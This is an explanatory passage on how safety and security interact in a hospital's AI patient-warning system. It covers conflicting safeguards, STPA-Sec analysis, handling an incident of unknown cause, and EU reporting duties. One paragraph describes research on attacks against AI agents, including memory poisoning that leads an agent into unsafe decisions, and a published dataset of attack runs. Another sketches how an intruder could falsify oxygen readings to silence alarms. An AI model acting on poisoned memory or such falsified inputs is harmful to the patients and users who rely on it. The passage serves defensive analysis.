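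### When one safeguard weakens another

The hospital chose each safeguard to deal with one kind of risk, but some safeguards also affect the other risks. Lin and colleagues list several conflicts between safety and security but give no experiments to show how large they are, so a hospital has to measure them in its own system.

Lowering the threshold for patients on beta-blockers makes alarm fatigue worse. In the trial data, the lower threshold would have caught 34 of the 40 patients instead of 24, but it would also have produced 300 more false alarms and raised the total number of alarms by 18%. If nurses respond promptly to 70% of alarms, they reach about 120 of the 172 patients whom the system caught before. The system would now catch 182, but nurses would reach fewer patients than before if the extra alarms pushed their prompt response rate below 66%. The hospital therefore tries the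 new threshold on a few wards first and monitors how quickly nurses respond.

Detailed explanations can help an attacker. Lin and colleagues warn that transparency might expose a model's weaknesses. Suppose the screen shows that a patient has eight points, that the alarm sounds at seven, and that an oxygen reading of 91% contributed three. An intruder who sees this knows that removing two points would silence the alarm. A false reading of 94% might be enough, and it would not look suspicious to a nurse.

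Ward staff need to know that the patient's oxygen is falling and her breathing is getting faster, so the screen can show that and leave the exact points in the log. But hiding the points is weak protection, since an attacker can also learn how a model behaves by trying many inputs. Some scoring tables are already public, including the one for the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use. Authentication protects the readings even if the attacker knows the whole formula.

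The supplier also offers a version that it trained on manipulated readings. On the same 200 patients, this version gives a timely alarm for 160, or 80%, which only just meets the specification. Eight of the 12 additional patients it misses take beta-blockers, so it catches only 16 of the 40 patients who take them. Lin and colleagues mention both the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs and the loss of fairness. The hospital declines the offer because authentication stops the laptop attack without changing the model, an option that is not available to an insurer that accepts photographs from anyone.

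Authentication requires new software in the gateway, but the hospital tested the system with the old software. Lin and colleagues note that a fix for one problem can introduce new safety risks or vulnerabilities. Repeating the full trial would take three months, too long to leave a known weakness open. Instead, the technicians replay the recorded readings of the 200 patients overnight and get the same alarms as before the update. This is good evidence that the scores have not changed, but the recordings enter the system after the gateway, so the replay does not test the new software.

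A manager then proposes that a second nurse confirm every alarm before anyone calls a doctor. At 19 alarms a day and six minutes each, this would take almost two hours of nursing time daily, some of it taken from the rounds the hospital has just made compulsory. If the second nurse wrongly dismissed 5% of the true alarms, about nine patients a quarter would lose their warning. The first nurse might also check less carefully, knowing that a colleague will look again. In Hoffmann's study, the company that ran the English-language test required two staff members to agree, and they still seem to have deferred to voice software whose flags were almost worthless. The hospital limits the second check to alarms that only just cross the threshold.

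### Assessing safety and security together

Safety engineers usually work from a list of hazards, and security specialists from a list of threats. Khlaaf considers threat modelling less suitable for finding the harm a system does, because it is meant to protect the system from its surroundings. But Khlaaf notes that a threat can lead to a hazard, or count as one. So engineers can put both on the same list.

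Ghosh and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, do this for AI agents by matching each security failure with the harm that could follow. If someone poisons an agent's memory, for example, the agent makes unsafe decisions based on a false history. They also published records of 10,796 complete runs of an AI research assistant, most of them attacks, with and without defences in place. The records include the intermediate steps, so researchers can follow an attack through the system. In 400 of the runs there is no attack, so researchers can use them to check whether a defence gets in the way of ordinary work.

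Security-informed safety starts from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Engineers go through the claims in the argument and ask of each whether it would still hold if somebody wanted it to be false. For the hospital, three of the claims might be:

| Claim in the safety case | If nobody interferes | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Two oxygen sensors rarely fail together | Each fails once in 1,000 readings, so both fail once in a million | An intruder in the gateway can falsify both at once |
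| Damaged readings do not get through | A checksum catches nearly all of them | The intruder computes a new checksum |
| Nurses notice what the system misses | Usually, if they visit often enough | Usually, because the intruder can't change what a nurse sees at the bedside |

The nurses' visits are the only protection here that works against both accidents and attacks, and the alarms had been making those visits less frequent. Three separate teams could easily have missed this connection. However, the method examines only the claims written in the safety case, so it will miss any weakness that the safety case doesn't mention.

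STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed from Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, does not need a finished safety case. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient getting worse without the staff knowing. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, in which the monitors inform the warning system, which alerts the nurses, who treat the patient.

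Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A control action, here the alarm, can be unsafe in four ways. It can be absent when it is needed, present when it does harm, badly timed, or too short or too long. Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones.

| Unsafe control action | An accidental cause | A deliberate cause |
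|---|---|---|
| No alarm for a patient who is getting worse | The gateway rejects a reading and repeats the last one it accepted | An intruder sends normal readings |
| Alarms for patients who are well | Loose sensors give low readings | An intruder sends low readings for 50 patients to keep the nurses busy |
| An alarm that comes too late | The laboratory falls behind | Someone floods the network with traffic |
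| An alarm that stops too soon | The sensor briefly gives a good reading | Someone cancels the alarm with a stolen password |

The analysts can now look for safeguards that work against both causes. If nurses compare the recorded oxygen level with a handheld meter on every round, they will catch a repeated reading as well as a false one. The hospital also doesn't have to guess who might attack it or why, which it has little way of knowing.

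STPA-Sec gives no probabilities, and it would not have revealed that the system catches only 60% of the patients on beta-blockers. The hospital would still need its trial, its security testers and its count of nurses' visits.

### The first hours of an incident with an unknown cause

Suppose the hospital installs the authentication update before anyone has done such an analysis. Eight days later, a nurse on her night round finds a man barely conscious. Her handheld meter shows an oxygen level of 82%, but the warning system has recorded 97% for the past three hours, and no alarm has sounded. The monitor may have broken, the update may be faulty, or somebody may have sent false readings.

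The staff treat the man and then check every other patient with a handheld meter, because other readings may be wrong too. Nobody can trust the automatic readings, whatever the cause, so the technicians cut the connection from the gateway to the warning system. They also block the supplier's remote access in case an intruder is using it. They disconnect the affected computers from the network but leave them running, because switching them off would erase their memory. The nurses go back to paper scoring charts until the technicians have a clean copy of the software on a separate computer, where nurses can type in readings by hand.

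The technicians also preserve evidence, starting with whatever would disappear first:

- the contents of the memory in the gateway and the server;
- the monitor's own record of its readings, which it overwrites after 24 hours;
- network traffic and login records, copied to a computer that an intruder could not have reached;
- the software versions, settings and model file, with a cryptographic hash of each;
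- the man's monitor, sensor and cable, as the nurse found them;
- the nurses' notes, and how far each device's clock is from the correct time.

The monitor's record shows the man's oxygen level falling from 97% to 82%, so the monitor measured correctly and the error arose somewhere between the monitor and the warning system.

The supplier suggests restarting the gateway and installing a newer version. That would be reasonable for an ordinary fault, but if there is an intruder, it would destroy evidence and leave any stolen password working. As with the bank's corrupted loan records, it is safer to assume an attack until someone has ruled it out.

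A simple calculation shows when the more cautious response is worth its cost. If *C* is the cost of treating a fault as an attack and *L* is the loss from overlooking an attack, the hospital should assume an attack as long as its probability is greater than

*p* = *C* / *L*

Suppose the investigation delays the repair by 36 hours, and the wards need eight extra nurses at €50 an hour each. *C* is then €14,400. If an overlooked intruder would cost €500,000, *p* is about 3%. The hospital's own testers got into the same feed within a day, so it can hardly put the probability of an attack below 3%. Counting harm to patients would lower *p* further. But the extra nurses are needed elsewhere, and the hospital cannot continue like this for weeks.

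The hospital needs to decide what evidence would rule out an attack. The technicians should be able to reproduce an accidental cause that accounts for all the wrong readings, and records that an intruder could not have changed should show no unexplained access. Finding no suspicious logins is not enough, because a skilled intruder may leave none.

On Wednesday afternoon they succeed. The new authentication codes include the time, so that nobody can record a genuine reading and resend it later. The clock in the man's monitor was slow, and late on Monday evening it fell more than two minutes behind, which is the most the gateway allows. The gateway then rejected every reading from that monitor and kept repeating the last one it had accepted, 97%, without reporting that readings were missing. Four other monitors with slow clocks produce the same result, and the protected login records contain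 nothing unusual.

The incident was a functional failure caused by the hospital's safeguard against attacks. The gateway's manufacturer changes the software so that it marks old readings as missing and sounds a technical alarm after ten minutes. This time the technicians test the update with real monitors, including some with wrong clocks and loose sensors.

### Which reports are due

Some reporting deadlines pass before the hospital knows the cause. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, covers larger hospitals. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the directive's definition of an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition does not require malice. If the incident is significant, for instance because it could severely disrupt the hospital's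 work, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours. Here the deadline falls in the early hours of Wednesday, before the technicians have found the slow clocks. The warning has to indicate whether the hospital suspects a malicious act, and at that point the hospital cannot rule one out.

The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products since 11 September 2026, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the first deadlines as 24 and 72 hours. The warning system is exempt as a medical device, but the gateway may be an ordinary network product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the reporting duty also covers products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. It suggests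 considering a voluntary report when it is unclear how to classify an event, and the gateway's manufacturer could make one on Tuesday.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadlines | In force? | Due in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The hospital | A significant incident, whatever its cause | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report a month later | Yes, through national laws | Yes, if the disruption is severe enough |
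| Medical Device Regulation | The warning system's manufacturer | A device problem that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm | 15 days; 10 after a death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes | Yes, within 10 days, unless the manufacturer can exclude its device as a cause |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The gateway's manufacturer | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report, for a vulnerability 14 days after a fix is available | Since 11 September 2026 | Probably not, since nobody exploited the flaw |
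| AI Act, Article 73 | The warning system's provider | For medical devices, only a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement | In practice from 2 August 2028 for medical devices | No |

A manufacturer that is unsure whether the Medical Device Regulation requires a report must submit one anyway. The hospital may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, because the GDPR counts the accidental alteration of personal data as a breach.

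Sources disagree about when Article 73 of the AI Act takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead give the dates on which the other high-risk duties start, which for medical devices is 2 August 2028. Under the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 73 has applied since August 2026 but covers only high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on the later dates, so in practice Article 73 does too.

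For high-risk systems in general, Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption is two days. Under the Commission's draft, deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours, and if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

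A provider must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the draft, such alterations include updating software, changing log files and overwriting training data. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule, so restarting and updating a device too early can be a legal problem as well as a technical one.

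Article 73 applies to medical devices only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, which the draft limits to significant interference on a large scale. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it more often in patients with dark skin. If this caused the hospital's warning system to miss many more of these patients, the provider might still have to report discrimination.

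These rules may change. The Commission proposed a reform of medical-device law in December 2025, and it was still open in September 2026 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act.

### A side effect that triggers no report

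In the opening example, nurses checked on quiet patients less often, and a man with sudden confusion lay unattended for hours. NIS2 requires no report, because all data and services were intact. The Cyber Resilience Act requires none from any manufacturer, because nobody exploited a vulnerability and there was no security incident. The AI Act requires none either, because the man's case does not involve a large-scale breach of fundamental rights.

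The Medical Device Regulation comes closest. Its definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect", but it is unclear whether that covers changes in nurses' habits. Somebody would also have to connect the man's case with the alarms, and the nurse on duty sees a busy night and a patient whose score was normal. Manufacturers must also report significant increases in expected side effects, even when no single case is serious. That would help only if the manufacturer had listed a drop in nurses' visits as an expected side effect and collected hospitals' figures on those visits.

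The gap extends beyond medical devices. The Commission's draft describes an incident under the AI Act as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. A system that causes harm while performing as planned does not fit this description. The draft also excludes incidents that result from unexpected user errors, and a provider could say that the nurses made one. The OECD's definition, which the draft quotes, covers harm from the "use" of an AI system as well as from its malfunction, so it could include the man's case.

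Article 82 of the AI Act allows authorities to demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the law but still endangers people. For medical devices, the procedures in medical-device law apply instead if they offer equivalent protection. In either case, an authority must first learn of the danger. The evidence here is the fall of 1.3 visits per shift, which the hospital knows about only because it counted visits before it switched the alarms on.
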